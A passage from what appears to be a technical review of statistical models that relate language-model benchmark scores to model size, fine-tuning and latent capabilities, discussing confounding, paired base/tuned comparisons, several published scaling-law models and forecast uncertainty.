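where the bars are averages over the tuned and untuned models. Suppose tuning has no effect, but people mostly tune recent base models that are 0.3 units better for their size than the average pretrained model on the leaderboard. The regression will then report a benefit of 0.3, twice the chat advantage it actually found. Hardy and colleagues include a term for the contributor but none for the base model, so they can't rule this out. The bias could also go the other way, if the untuned models come mostly from large companies with good data and many tuned ones descend from weaker bases.

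Selection is a particular problem for merges. People tend to merge models that already do well, and they can make many merges with little compute and submit only the best. Suppose someone makes ten merges that are as good as chat models on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the general factor. The best of the ten will be about 0.46 above the average, which is more than the 0.40 difference between merges and chat models. The submitted merge really is better, but we can't infer from it what to expect from merging two models.

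The coefficient for continuous pretraining also looks more like selection than an effect of the training. It would be strange if further pretraining usually made a model only as capable as one half its size. People may continue pretraining for purposes that these benchmarks don't measure, such as teaching a model another language.

### The base model as a common cause

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) addresses the confounding by treating the base model as a common cause of all the capabilities and fine-tuning as an intervention on them.

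They started with 4,576 models from the leaderboard and identified the original base model for 3,360 of them. The leaderboard has a column for the base model, but it often lists another fine-tune, so they used model names, architectures and parameter counts instead. They left out models they couldn't confidently match to a base.

They also found that fine-tunes of different bases do not all vary in the same way. In a principal component analysis of all the scores, three components explain about 97 per cent of the variance. When they repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight most common bases, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave nearly the same three components, but Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-0.5B gave clearly different ones. Any analysis that fits one set of loadings to the whole leaderboard, including the bifactor model, may therefore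 describe some bases poorly.

For the fine-tunes of base $k$, Jin and colleagues assume

$$z = A_k z + \Omega_k^{1/2}\varepsilon, \qquad x = Gz$$

Here $x$ contains a model's six benchmark scores and $z$ its three latent capabilities. The sources $\varepsilon$ are independent influences, such as different choices in fine-tuning, and $\Omega_k$ sets their strength. The matrix $A_k$ describes how the capabilities affect one another and may differ between bases. The matrix $G$, which turns capabilities into scores, must be the same for every base.

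The method has three steps:

1. For each base, find the combinations of benchmark scores that are as independent of one another as possible. This is independent component analysis, and it works only if the sources are not normally distributed.
2. Look for one ordering of the capabilities, and one matrix $G$, that fit the results for all the bases. A capability may affect those after it in the ordering but not those before it.
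3. Try every ordering and keep the one that leaves the sources least entangled.

The method identifies the ordering from differences between base models, so the weights in $A_k$ must vary enough from one base model to another. Even if every assumption holds, it recovers each capability only as a mixture with the capabilities before it in the ordering. Jin and colleagues resolve this by choosing the mixture that best matches a single benchmark.

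The fit was best without Qwen2-7B. For the other four base models, the measure of entanglement was 0.04, where 0 means fully independent sources. The first of the three capabilities closely follows BBH (R-squared of 0.94), and Jin and colleagues call it foundational general capability. It affects the second, which follows IFEval (R-squared of 0.90) and which they interpret as instruction following. Both can affect the third, which is almost identical to the MATH score. Each extra unit of instruction following adds about 0.3 units of mathematics in the two Llama models and 0.5 to 0.6 in the two Qwen models.

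They attribute the link between instruction following and mathematics to the need to read a problem correctly and write the answer in the right format. The leaderboard's strict marking of mathematics would produce the same link even if tuning taught a model no mathematics. Part of the link may also come from the formula for the instruction-following capability, which gives IFEval a weight of 0.93 and MATH a weight of 0.77, so a model with a high mathematics score counts as better at following instructions.

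The rest of the structure is less stable. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first capability changed from general ability to a contrast between general reasoning and specialised skills, though the effect of instruction following on mathematics remained. Removing fine-tunes that were worse on average than their own base model raised the entanglement to 0.13. On the first version of the leaderboard, which used different benchmarks, the first capability was truthfulness.

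### The fine-tuning check

To test the causal structure, Jin and colleagues also trained four base models on the prompts from IFEval, using answers written by GPT-4, and compared the scores before and after. The prediction in the last column of the table is each model's gain on IFEval multiplied by the estimated effect of instruction following on mathematics. It is approximate because the latent capability is not exactly the IFEval score. Gemma-2-9B has no prediction because it was not among the four bases in the causal model.

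| Base model | IFEval | MuSR | GPQA | MATH | MATH, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +38 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17 | −1 | +1 | +5 | +10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +19 | −2 | −4 | +3 | +10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +47 | −2 | −3 | −1 | – |

The gains on IFEval are weak evidence because the models had trained on the test's prompts. The MATH scores are better evidence, and they rose by half the predicted amount or less. Each of these scores has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so only the gain of Qwen2.5-7B is much larger than we would expect from noise. The experiment supports the finding that Qwen models benefit more than Llama models, but suggests that the causal model overestimates the effect.

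The instruction-tuned versions of these base models gained more in mathematics, up to 26 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues count this as further support, although they left out models specialised in mathematics. But ordinary instruction tuning may include worked mathematics problems, so these gains don't isolate the effect of following instructions.

Training the models in the same way on BBH barely improved even their BBH scores. The researchers conclude that general capability depends mostly on pretraining compute, which agrees with the small difference between chat and pretrained models on the general factor.

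### Pairing each tuned model with its own base

Comparing a tuned model with its own base removes everything the two have in common, including size, pretraining data and computation. If both get the same items and the benchmark's loading is $L$, the difference between their scores is

$$y_{\text{tuned}} - y_{\text{base}} = L\gamma + \delta + (e_{\text{tuned}} - e_{\text{base}})$$

where $\delta$ is the differential error. The quality of the base, $q$, has dropped out.

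The table compares this design with the other two. The latent column repeats the coefficients for chat models with a template. The next column is Jin and colleagues' estimate of the average effect of fine-tuning among models with the same pretraining compute, in leaderboard points. The last column is the average difference between instruction-tuned versions and their base, in percentage points, calculated from Jin and colleagues' scores for the same four base models.

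| Benchmark | Latent regression (factor units) | Same pretraining computation (points) | Same base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +1.84 | +13.9 | +39 |
| MATH Level 5 | −0.02 | +3.7 | +12 |
| BBH | −0.02 | −0.9 | +3 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.17 | −4.4 | −1 |
| GPQA | −0.38 | −2.2 | −4 |
| MuSR | −1.21 | +1.6 | −1 |

All three designs show a large gain on IFEval. The gain is smaller in the middle column, probably because that column covers all fine-tuning, not just instruction tuning. The mathematics results are compatible, although they seem to conflict. The latent coefficient measures what the MATH items share beyond the general factor. The old scorer was strict about format, which would lower this coefficient if the data include any of the old scores.

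For MuSR, the latent regression shows a loss that the other designs don't. If a typical MuSR item had loadings of only 0.5, the coefficients for a chat model with a template would lower an average MuSR score from 43 to 28 per cent. The actual changes from the four base models were +3, −2, −2 and −4 points, and a single MuSR score has a standard error of almost 2 points. The typical loadings may be much smaller than 0.5, but then the coefficient of −1.03 would correspond to a difference too small to matter in practice. Either way, there is little evidence that instruction tuning damages the kind of reasoning MuSR tests.

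The evidence for a loss on GPQA is stronger. All four base models scored 2 to 8 points higher than their instruction-tuned versions, and the estimated effect of tuning is negative in all three designs. Since GPQA is a multiple-choice test, the lower scores could still be an effect of format.

Pairing doesn't remove $\delta$, because the tuned model in a pair is often the only one evaluated with a chat template. People also still choose which tuned models to publish, and the average applies only to the bases they chose to tune. Jin and colleagues similarly warn that their own estimates are causal only if different bases receive the same mix of fine-tuning. If researchers prefer Qwen models for mathematics projects, for example, the larger gains of Qwen models in mathematics may come from the projects rather than the base.

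A latent regression could use the same idea by giving each base model its own intercept:

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{b(i),k} + \boldsymbol\gamma_k^\top \mathbf{D}_i + e_{ik}$$

Here $b(i)$ is the base of model $i$. The intercepts should be fixed, not random, because a random effect assumes that the quality of a base is unrelated to whether people tune it. The size term drops out because nearly all the descendants of a base have the same size. This regression could estimate the effect of tuning but not the size slope, so converting that effect into parameters would need a slope from elsewhere.

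### Preparation for the test

Even a well-paired comparison can't show whether post-training made a model more capable or only gave it practice at the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call such practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It requires only training data that resemble the test, not leaked questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) summarise that work in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, saying that differences in preparation distort model comparisons, rankings and scaling laws.

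Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors adjust scaling laws for a model's release date, because later models are more likely to have had this practice. They argue that it became more common after November 2023. Jin and colleagues found a break in the leaderboard data at about that time. The main components of the scores were almost the same in 2022 as in 2023, and almost the same in 2024 as in 2025, by year of upload, but they differed considerably between the two periods. However, adjusting for date also removes any real progress that newer models have made.

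Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tune every model on each benchmark's own training set before testing it. If this makes the models equally well prepared, the remaining differences reflect what they call model potential. For example, suppose a post-trained model scores 60 and its base model scores 50. If they score 66 and 65 after the same fine-tuning, nine points of the original ten-point gap came from differences in preparation.

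They fine-tuned 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, on each of 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. For each model and benchmark, they trained for five epochs at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

The benchmarks then ranked the models much more similarly. The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs in the same order rose from about 76 to 88 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

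The effect on tuned models is clear on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions with free-text answers. Without extra training, Gemma-2-9B ranked 1st and its instruction-tuned version 17th, while Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and its tuned version 24th. After identical training, the Gemma models ranked 1st and 2nd and the Qwen models 3rd and 4th. Instruction tuning had apparently affected how these models answered questions much more than it affected their knowledge. A regression on the original scores would have indicated a large loss of knowledge.

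After the extra training, a single component explained 86 per cent of the variance in scores across all the models, and 93 per cent within one family. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional components in ordinary scores may reflect exposure to particular tasks. If so, some benchmark-specific factors in the latent regression may measure preparation more than capability. This is most likely for the IFEval factor, because it responds strongly to tuning and barely to size.

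But the experiment didn't include IFEval or MuSR, and most of its benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Their method also estimates something different from the regression, namely what a model could do after further training. But someone who downloads a chat model benefits from its ability to follow instructions, even if a few epochs of training could give its base model the same ability.

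## Other latent models that include size

Several other teams have modeled benchmark scores as depending on latent capabilities, which in turn depend on model size. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses principal components as the capabilities. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) proposes scaling laws for a few skills that all language models share. Cai and colleagues, who include the whole Sloth team, developed that idea into a statistical model with standard errors. Kearns added model size to a factor analysis.

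Most of these latent models group language models into families, whose members share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The Llama 2 family, for example, has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows what each approach allows to vary and where it places the noise.

| Approach | What a family has of its own | What a single model has of its own | Where the noise goes |
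|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Intercept and slope | Components calculated from its scores | Into the components |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Intercept | Nothing | Into the scores |
| Cai and colleagues | Random intercept | Nothing | Into the scores |
| Kearns | Nothing | A residual for each factor | Into the scores |
| Hardy and colleagues | Nothing, but each contributor has an intercept | A residual for each capability | Into the individual answers |

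### Principal components as predictors

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three about 97 per cent. The researchers then used the components in two regressions:

$$s_i \approx a_f + b_f \log_{10} C_i, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p_i) \approx c_0 + c_1 s_i$$

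Here $s_i$ is a component score of model $i$, $C_i$ is the computation used to train it, and $p_i$ is its success rate on another task. The first equation has its own intercept and slope for each family $f$. The second is the same for all families and doesn't need $C_i$, so it also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers kept the amount of computation secret.

The second equation predicted the performance of strong models from that of weak ones much better than computation did. The typical error for the held-out models fell from about 35 percentage points to 10 on two-digit multiplication, and from 11 to 6 on unscrambling words. The team published its formulas in May 2024, tested them that September on 20 more models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reports that the predictions held up.

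The slopes in the first equation vary a lot. A tenfold increase in computation raised the first component by 0.13 in the OPT family and by 0.58 in Code Llama. Ruan and colleagues attribute such differences to how efficiently each family turns computation into capability. But the six families with slopes below 0.2 were also among the weakest, with component scores of about zero or less. A component is a weighted sum of raw scores, which rise slowly near the guessing rate, so some of these families may have been improving as fast as the others on a scale without a floor.

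Noise causes a different problem in the second equation, where it attenuates the slope just as errors in recorded size do. The benchmark scores contain noise, so the components do too. Ruan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their capabilities are "functions of fully observable properties", because nobody has to estimate a latent variable. Let $s_i = S_i + v_i$, where $S_i$ is the capability and $v_i$ the noise. Regressing task performance on $s_i$ gives a slope of $c_1 k$ instead of $c_1$, where $k$ is the reliability of $s_i$ among the models in the regression.

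The attenuation does no harm if we only want to predict models like those in the regression, because their scores contain the same kind of noise and the flatter line is the best linear predictor for them. It matters when we extrapolate from weak models to strong ones. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.05 and capabilities have a variance of 1 among all models, but only 0.25 among the weak models used for fitting. The reliability is 0.95 overall, but $k$ is only 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. If the true slope is 2, a model 2 units above the average weak model should be 4 log-odds above it on the task, but the regression predicts 3.3. If the strong model solves a task half the time, the regression would predict 34 per cent.

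The first component should have little noise, since it combines all eight benchmarks. The others may be noisier. The third gives a weight of 0.83 to HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so this component includes nearly all of that benchmark's sampling error.

Noise in several components also makes it hard to say which capabilities matter for a task. Ruan and colleagues translated their coefficients back into weights on the original benchmarks. Programming had the largest weight for both AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. But GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, had a weight of −0.42 for AgentBench and 2.28 for AgentBoard. Mathematical ability seems unlikely to help with one set of agent tasks and hurt with the other, and we can't tell from the good predictions whether such weights are right.

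Posterior mean scores can help here. They shrink the slope when capability is the outcome, but they remove the attenuation when it is the predictor, because the average task performance of models with given scores depends on their average capability:

$$E(\mathrm{logit}\,p_i \mid \text{scores}) = c_0 + c_1\, E(S_i \mid \text{scores})$$

For extrapolation, the scores should come from a latent model that includes size. Otherwise the formula pulls a large model's score towards the average of the small ones, and the forecast is again too low.

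### Shared slopes and family efficiency

Sloth gives every family the same slopes. For skill $k$ of a model from family $f$ with $N$ parameters and $T$ training tokens, Maia Polo and colleagues assume

$$\theta_{fk} = \alpha_{fk} + \beta_{k1}\log N + \beta_{k2}\log T + \beta_{k3}\log N \log T$$

The intercept $\alpha_{fk}$ is the family's efficiency, an idea from economics, where similar equations describe how well firms turn labour and capital into output. It includes the effects of data quality, post-training and everything else the family's members share. The score on each benchmark is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the skills, with a floor at the guessing rate.

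Shared slopes allow a large model's scores to be predicted from those of one small model in its family. The small model's scores determine the family's intercept, and the slopes come from other families. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 30 families and 12 benchmarks from both versions of the leaderboard. For each family, they fitted Sloth to the other families and that family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of its larger models. Sloth often had smaller errors than laws based on total computation, including one that predicted Ruan's principal components. It did about as well as or better than a version with a separate curve for each benchmark, so reducing the benchmarks to a few skills lost little accuracy.

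Because each family's intercept can take any value, Sloth's slopes come entirely from comparisons within families. This protects the slopes from confounding between size and recipe, but it means that a family with only one model provides no information about them. If a developer trains all the models in a family on the same text, that family also provides no information about the effect of more text.

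When the team fitted three skills, it named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, based on which benchmarks depended on each. Reasoning depended mostly on size and little on training text, while knowledge depended strongly on both. The naming is sensitive to the number of skills. With two, instruction following merged with other abilities, and with four, the three-skill interpretation no longer held.

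Sloth has no term for a single model's deviation from its family's curve, so it assigns the same skills to any two models with the same family, size and amount of training text. It treats any difference between their scores as noise. The fitting method limits the influence of unusual scores by making the penalty for errors above one percentage point grow linearly rather than quadratically.

Leaving out the term also helps when the skills are used as predictors. Maia Polo and colleagues used them to forecast how well Llama 3 70B would complete code. They calculated each model's skills from its family, size and training text, not from its own noisy scores, so a model's true skill is the calculated one plus a deviation. If the deviation is unrelated to the calculated skill, it adds scatter to the second regression without flattening the slope. But if a family has only one model, its intercept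 is fitted to that model's scores alone, so the calculated skills still contain the noise in those scores.

### Family effects with standard errors

Cai and colleagues keep Sloth's equation for the skills but treat the family intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution. Each score follows a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with

$$E(y_{ij}) = \mu_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y_{ij}) = \frac{\mu_{ij}(1-\mu_{ij})}{1+\phi_j}$$

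where $\mu_{ij}$ comes from the logistic curve. If benchmark $j$ had $n$ independent items and no other source of noise, $\phi_j$ would be $n-1$, which is several hundred for IFEval. A much smaller estimate would mean that scores stray from the family curves by more than sampling error. (The printed formula for the density has $\mu - 1$ where it needs $1 - \mu$, but the variance formula is correct.)

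The skills would have no fixed meaning without a further restriction, so Cai and colleagues choose four anchor benchmarks that each depend on only one skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning. The other eight benchmarks can depend on all four skills. Unlike the factors in the bifactor model, the skills can be correlated across families.

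The data cover 168 models in 75 families from the leaderboard's first version and 216 models in 146 families from the second. The table converts the estimated slopes to changes per tenfold increase, in standard deviations of skill between families. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Skill | Size slope at 1 trillion tokens | Token slope at 1 billion parameters | Size slope at 10 trillion tokens |
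|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.99 (0.15) | 1.78 (0.23) | 1.13 |
| Instruction following | 0.44 (0.12) | 0.75 (0.20) | 1.25 |
| Common sense | 1.93 (0.13) | 0.88 (0.20) | 1.73 |
| Logic and language | 1.51 (0.18) | 1.02 (0.26) | 1.56 |

The last column uses the product term. Cai and colleagues observe that instruction following is less strongly associated with size and text than the other skills are, and suggest that this is because it comes largely from post-training. But the association is weaker only near 1 trillion tokens and 1 billion parameters, where the product term is close to zero. At 10 trillion tokens, the size slope for instruction following is nearly three times as steep as at 1 trillion, and slightly steeper than the slope for mathematics.

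The slopes also differ from Sloth's. Sloth has a single reasoning skill for mathematics, science and logic, which depends mostly on size. Cai and colleagues separate mathematics from logic and find that mathematics depends more on training text. Whether reasoning needs size or data therefore depends on which benchmarks count as reasoning.

Cai and colleagues use the slopes to calculate the best division of a fixed training budget between model size and training tokens. For about $6.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the best choice for mathematics is a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and the best for logic is one with 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens. These extremes come largely from the form of the equation. Without a product term, skill is linear in log size and log tokens, and the budget fixes their sum, so shifting resources towards the one with the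 steeper slope always helps until the search reaches the edge of the permitted range. Both token counts above are at an edge of that range. Only instruction following has a product term large enough to produce a balanced recommendation, of 2.1 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

The standard errors in the table are probably too small. They are calculated as if families were independent, but Cai and colleagues put each fine-tuned model in a different family from its base. For example, they count seven versions of a model called calme, all built on Qwen2-7B, as seven independent families.

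Random intercepts also change which comparisons are used to estimate the slopes. In the second leaderboard's data, at least 76 of the 146 families must have only one model. These families would not help Sloth estimate the slopes, but Cai and colleagues can use them because they also compare models across families. This gives them more data but again allows confounding between size and recipe, since a random intercept assumes that a family's efficiency is unrelated to the size of its models.

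As in Sloth, no language model has its own residual within its family. An unusually good training run, which improves all of a language model's scores together, is therefore treated as independent noise on each benchmark. Suppose differences between training runs shift all of a language model's scores together with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each benchmark adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The total standard deviation for one benchmark is 2.8 points, which the beta distribution can represent correctly. But for the average of six benchmarks, the latent model implies a standard deviation of 1.2 points, when the true figure is 2.2. Its intervals for averages can therefore be much too narrow even when its intervals for single benchmarks are right.

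Cai and colleagues tested predictions only for individual benchmarks. They withheld six models, including Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B, but kept smaller members of the same families in the data. Nearly all of the 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the actual scores. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks and wide for GPQA and MuSR, where performance did not rise consistently with size. There were at most 72 intervals, and prediction errors for the same model are correlated, so the test can't show whether the coverage is really 95 per cent.

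To study instruction tuning, the team compared the estimated intercepts of Yi-1.5 and Yi-1.5-chat, which share their base models. The chat family was clearly better at following instructions and hardly different in the other three skills. It may have gained slightly in mathematics, but one pair of families is too few to settle this. Maia Polo and colleagues had compared more pairs and also found a large gain in instruction following, but they describe the effect on reasoning as a moderate loss in one place and as having no clear direction in another. Both sets of results fit the paired comparisons in the previous section, where tuning greatly improved IFEval scores and changed most others little.

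### Size upstream of the factors

Kearns used many more models but only one benchmark. The data are the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BBH, such as detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking objects as people swap them. The model has five factors, and each depends on log size:

$$\mathbf{f}_i = \mathbf{w}\log N_i + \mathbf{r}_i, \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = \Lambda\,\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{e}_i$$

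The residuals $\mathbf{r}_i$ allow models of the same size to differ in capability, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ contains a separate error for each subtask. The analysis does not include model families or training text. Kearns first transformed the scores to undo the logistic curve and the guessing floor, because the software could fit only straight lines. The table compares this model with the same factor analysis without size.

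| Measure | Without size | With size | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | Higher |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | Lower |
| SRMR | 0.011 | 0.014 | Lower |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | Lower |

SRMR is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. Both versions fit well by the usual standards. The version without size does slightly better on the first three measures, but the version with size does much better on AIC and BIC, which weigh the likelihood against the number of parameters. Kearns relies on AIC and BIC and concludes that including size gives a more parsimonious explanation.

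The lower AIC shows that size helps to predict the scores. The version with size uses one more piece of information about each language model, and any useful information raises the likelihood. Averaged over 4,395 models, the improvement is about what we would get from a relationship with an R-squared of 0.53. The AIC of a model with a general factor that depends on size would improve by a similar amount, so the comparison isn't evidence against a general factor.

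The fit is slightly worse because the model uses only five coefficients to reproduce size's 19 relationships with the subtasks. These 14 restrictions raise the chi-squared statistic, which measures total misfit, by 580. If the restrictions were true, we would expect an increase of about 14. Size therefore seems to affect some subtasks other than through the five factors.

Kearns also tested how well the capability factors predict scores on a new task, holding out each subtask in turn and estimating the factors from the other 18. A regression on these factors, fitted to the 80 per cent of models that scored lowest on the held-out subtask, then predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.156 for the factors, 1.473 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for size alone.

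The factors' advantage over principal components is uncertain. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64 from an unpaired test, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. A paired test on the published errors gives about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One subtask, which involves working out when a person was free to go somewhere, accounts for 70 per cent of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. In theory the factors should extrapolate better because they separate out noise and use model size, but these results can't confirm that.

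### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns includes size in the model, as do Hardy and colleagues, but they draw opposite conclusions about general capability. When Kearns left size out and used untransformed scores, one dominant factor explained 72 per cent of the variance the subtasks share. With size included and the scores transformed, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size, and that including size "shows this factor to be illusory". Hardy and colleagues keep a general factor and estimate how much of it depends on size.

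The two descriptions can fit exactly the same data. Take two abilities, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and log size $x$, all with a variance of 1. In the first description, a general factor $g$ depends on size and affects both abilities:

$$g = 0.6x + u, \qquad f_1 = g + d_1, \qquad f_2 = g + d_2$$

Let $u$ have a variance of 0.24 and $d_1$ and $d_2$ a variance of 0.40 each, all independent. The second description has no general factor. Size affects each ability directly, and the residuals are correlated:

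$$f_1 = 0.6x + r_1, \qquad f_2 = 0.6x + r_2$$

Here the residuals have a variance of 0.64 and a covariance of 0.24. Both descriptions imply the same table of covariances:

| | $x$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $f_1$ | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The covariance of 0.6 between the abilities consists of 0.36 from size and 0.24 from something else. In the first description, the 0.24 comes from general capability that size doesn't explain, and in the second it is an unexplained correlation. No amount of data on these three variables could distinguish the two. With four or more abilities, a single general factor can be tested because it constrains the leftover covariances. For example, the leftover covariance of abilities 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 must equal the leftover covariance of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4. Kearns's five factors would be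 enough for this test.

The claim that the general factor is *only* size is easier to test. It implies that the 0.24 is really zero, so abilities should be uncorrelated among models of the same size. But in Kearns's data, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts.

That drop is almost exactly what a general factor partly explained by size would produce. If all subtasks depend equally on one factor, their correlation is $r$, and size explains a share $R^2$ of the factor, then the correlation after removing size is

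$$r' = \frac{r\,(1 - R^2)}{1 - r R^2}$$

Size explained 47 per cent of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor. With $r = 0.64$, this implies $r' = 0.48$, which matches the observed value. If size explained all of the variance, $r'$ would be zero.

Measurement error can't account for all of the variance that size leaves unexplained, which is about half. If the factor had a reliability of 0.85 and errors in the recorded sizes gave an attenuation factor of 0.83, size would explain $0.47/(0.85 \times 0.83)$, or about two-thirds, of the variance. Both corrections are probably too large. In the latent regression of Hardy and colleagues, size explains about 22 per cent of the variance in the general factor among models with the same labels and contributor. To explain 95 per cent, the slope on size would have to be about 8.7 instead of 1.05.

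Kearns's dominant factor broke up because the scores were transformed, not because size was included. The version with transformed scores but no size already had three large factors, which accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns's factors can also correlate, so a general capability could be present in the correlations between them without being a separate factor. None of the four models Kearns compared includes both size and an explicit general factor, so the thesis doesn't test the alternative that Hardy and colleagues propose.

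Cai and colleagues find family effects that remain after accounting for model size and training text, and several of these effects are correlated. The correlation is above 0.5 between logic and mathematics, between logic and common sense, and between common sense and instruction following. Families that are better at one skill than expected for their size and training text thus tend to be better at others. This could reflect better data or better training methods, but also a shared tendency to answer in the format the benchmarks require.

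Their slopes do support Kearns on another point, that size affects the scores through more than a general factor. If size and training text both acted only through that factor, the ratio of the two slopes would be the same for every skill, but it is about 0.6 for mathematics and 2.2 for common sense. Hardy and colleagues allow for this by giving each specific factor its own slope.

How closely general capability tracks scale also depends on which models are studied. Within the families that Ruan and colleagues studied, training compute explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the first component, although most families have only a few models. General capability and scale are therefore almost interchangeable when the recipe stays the same, but they are less closely related across thousands of models with different recipes. Kearns's warning is sound for a study of one family, where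 the factor found by an analysis without size would mostly reflect parameter count.

The most direct test would be to fit the factors to models of a single size. The leaderboard has many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and an analyst could keep one per base model so that traits inherited from a shared base don't create false correlations. If a general factor still appears, it can't be a proxy for parameter count. Adding the amount of training text for those models would then show how much of the factor is explained by more data.

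## Using the slopes to forecast

A forecaster can use the size slope and the post-training effects to predict how capable an unreleased model will be, and to estimate how much past progress came from larger models and how much from better methods. Predictions for a single model have wide intervals, mainly because models of the same size differ so much in capability. The split of past progress depends heavily on the size slope, because any progress that size doesn't explain is attributed to better methods.

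### A forecast for one model

Suppose a new developer plans to release a chat model with 70 billion parameters. We want to forecast its general factor as estimated from 30 items, the number in each of the samples that Hardy and colleagues drew. The new model is about ten times larger than the average one on the leaderboard, so with a slope of 1.05 we expect it to be 1.05 units above an average-sized model with the same labels. The variance of the forecast error is

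$$(x - \bar x)^2\,\mathrm{SE}(\beta)^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the average slope, which matters more the further the new model's log size $x$ is from the average $\bar x$. The second is the real variation in capability between models of the same size and labels, including variation between families. The third is noise in the test.

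To allow for related models, we assume that the 4,281 models carry only as much information about size as 100 independent ones. The standard error of the slope is then 0.20. The variance between models is 1 by definition of the unit, and differences between contributors add about 0.04. A reliability of 0.85 gives a test error variance of about 0.18.

| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
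| Average slope | 0.04 | 3% |
| Differences between models | 1.04 | 83% |
| Test noise | 0.18 | 14% |
| Total | 1.26 | 100% |

The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.1 to 3.2, so the new model could easily be worse than an average 7-billion-parameter one. Even with a perfect test and an exactly known slope, the interval would only narrow from ±2.2 to ±2.0 units.

The latent regression has no term for families, so it can't show how much of the 1.04 comes from them. The variance components for observed scores give a rough idea. They imply that if a 70-billion-parameter model has an unfamiliar contributor, architecture and deployment type, differences between such groups contribute a standard deviation of 14 points to the forecast of its leaderboard average. Everything specific to one benchmark, including noise, contributes about 5 points, and an error of 1 point in the slope contributes about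 1. The group differences therefore make up nearly 90 per cent of the variance, although they include some chance variation between individual models. The forecast interval is about ±29 points, while the expected advantage over a 7-billion-parameter model is only 11.

Scores from a smaller model of the same family would remove much of this variation. Cai and colleagues found that, even then, the width of their prediction intervals came mainly from score variation that their model doesn't explain. Estimation error contributed less, so more data on the slope would not narrow the intervals much.

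*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against refitting a curve to resampled data and using the spread of the fitted curves as a prediction interval. That spread leaves out how far a new observation may fall from the curve, so the interval can be much too narrow. In the example, this method would give an interval of 0.7 to 1.4.

The paper recommends conformal prediction, which uses prediction errors on held-out data. With 39 held-out models, the range from the lowest to the highest error covers a new model's error 95 per cent of the time, if the new model is comparable to them. To forecast a larger model, one should therefore hold out the largest models in the data, preferably from families not used in the fit.

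### Larger, closed and newer models

The leaderboard contains mostly small and mid-sized models, and the largest recorded size is 141 billion parameters. Some open models now have more than ten times as many. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, uncertainty in the slope would account for 16 per cent of the variance, up from 3 per cent. That estimate assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

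Leading developers rarely disclose their models' parameter counts, so the forecaster has to guess $x$. If the guess is typically off by a factor of three, this adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 units and widens the first interval from ±2.2 to ±2.4. A more serious problem is that the forecast is centred on the average open model. A leading company probably has better data and methods than the average contributor, so the forecast for its model is likely to be too low.

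The labels also leave out two important parts of current practice. A chat model may or may not have had large-scale reinforcement learning, and it may write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A regression for such models would need at least two more terms:

$$\theta_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma D_i + \rho R_i + \tau T_i + e_i$$

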